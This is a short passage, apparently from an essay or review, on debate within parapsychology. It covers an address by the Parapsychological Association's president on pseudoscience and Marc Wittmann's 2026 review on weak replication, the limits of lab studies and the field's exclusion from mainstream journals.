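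Within the field, the question is open. The president of the Parapsychological Association titled his address *Are Parapsychologists Practicing Pseudoscience?* (Mayer, 2026) after a philosopher invited him to a workshop on gatekeeping in science. Marc Wittmann, a psychologist who helped run Walleczek's three studies, published a review the same autumn, *Beyond self, time, and space* (Wittmann, 2026). He acknowledges small effects and inconsistent replication, but suggests that laboratories may be a poor place to find experiences that usually arise at emotional moments in people's lives. He wants researchers to combine experiments with careful study of what people say they experienced. He also writes that mainstream journals often reject experimental work on the subject quickly, and that standard textbooks still leave most of it out.
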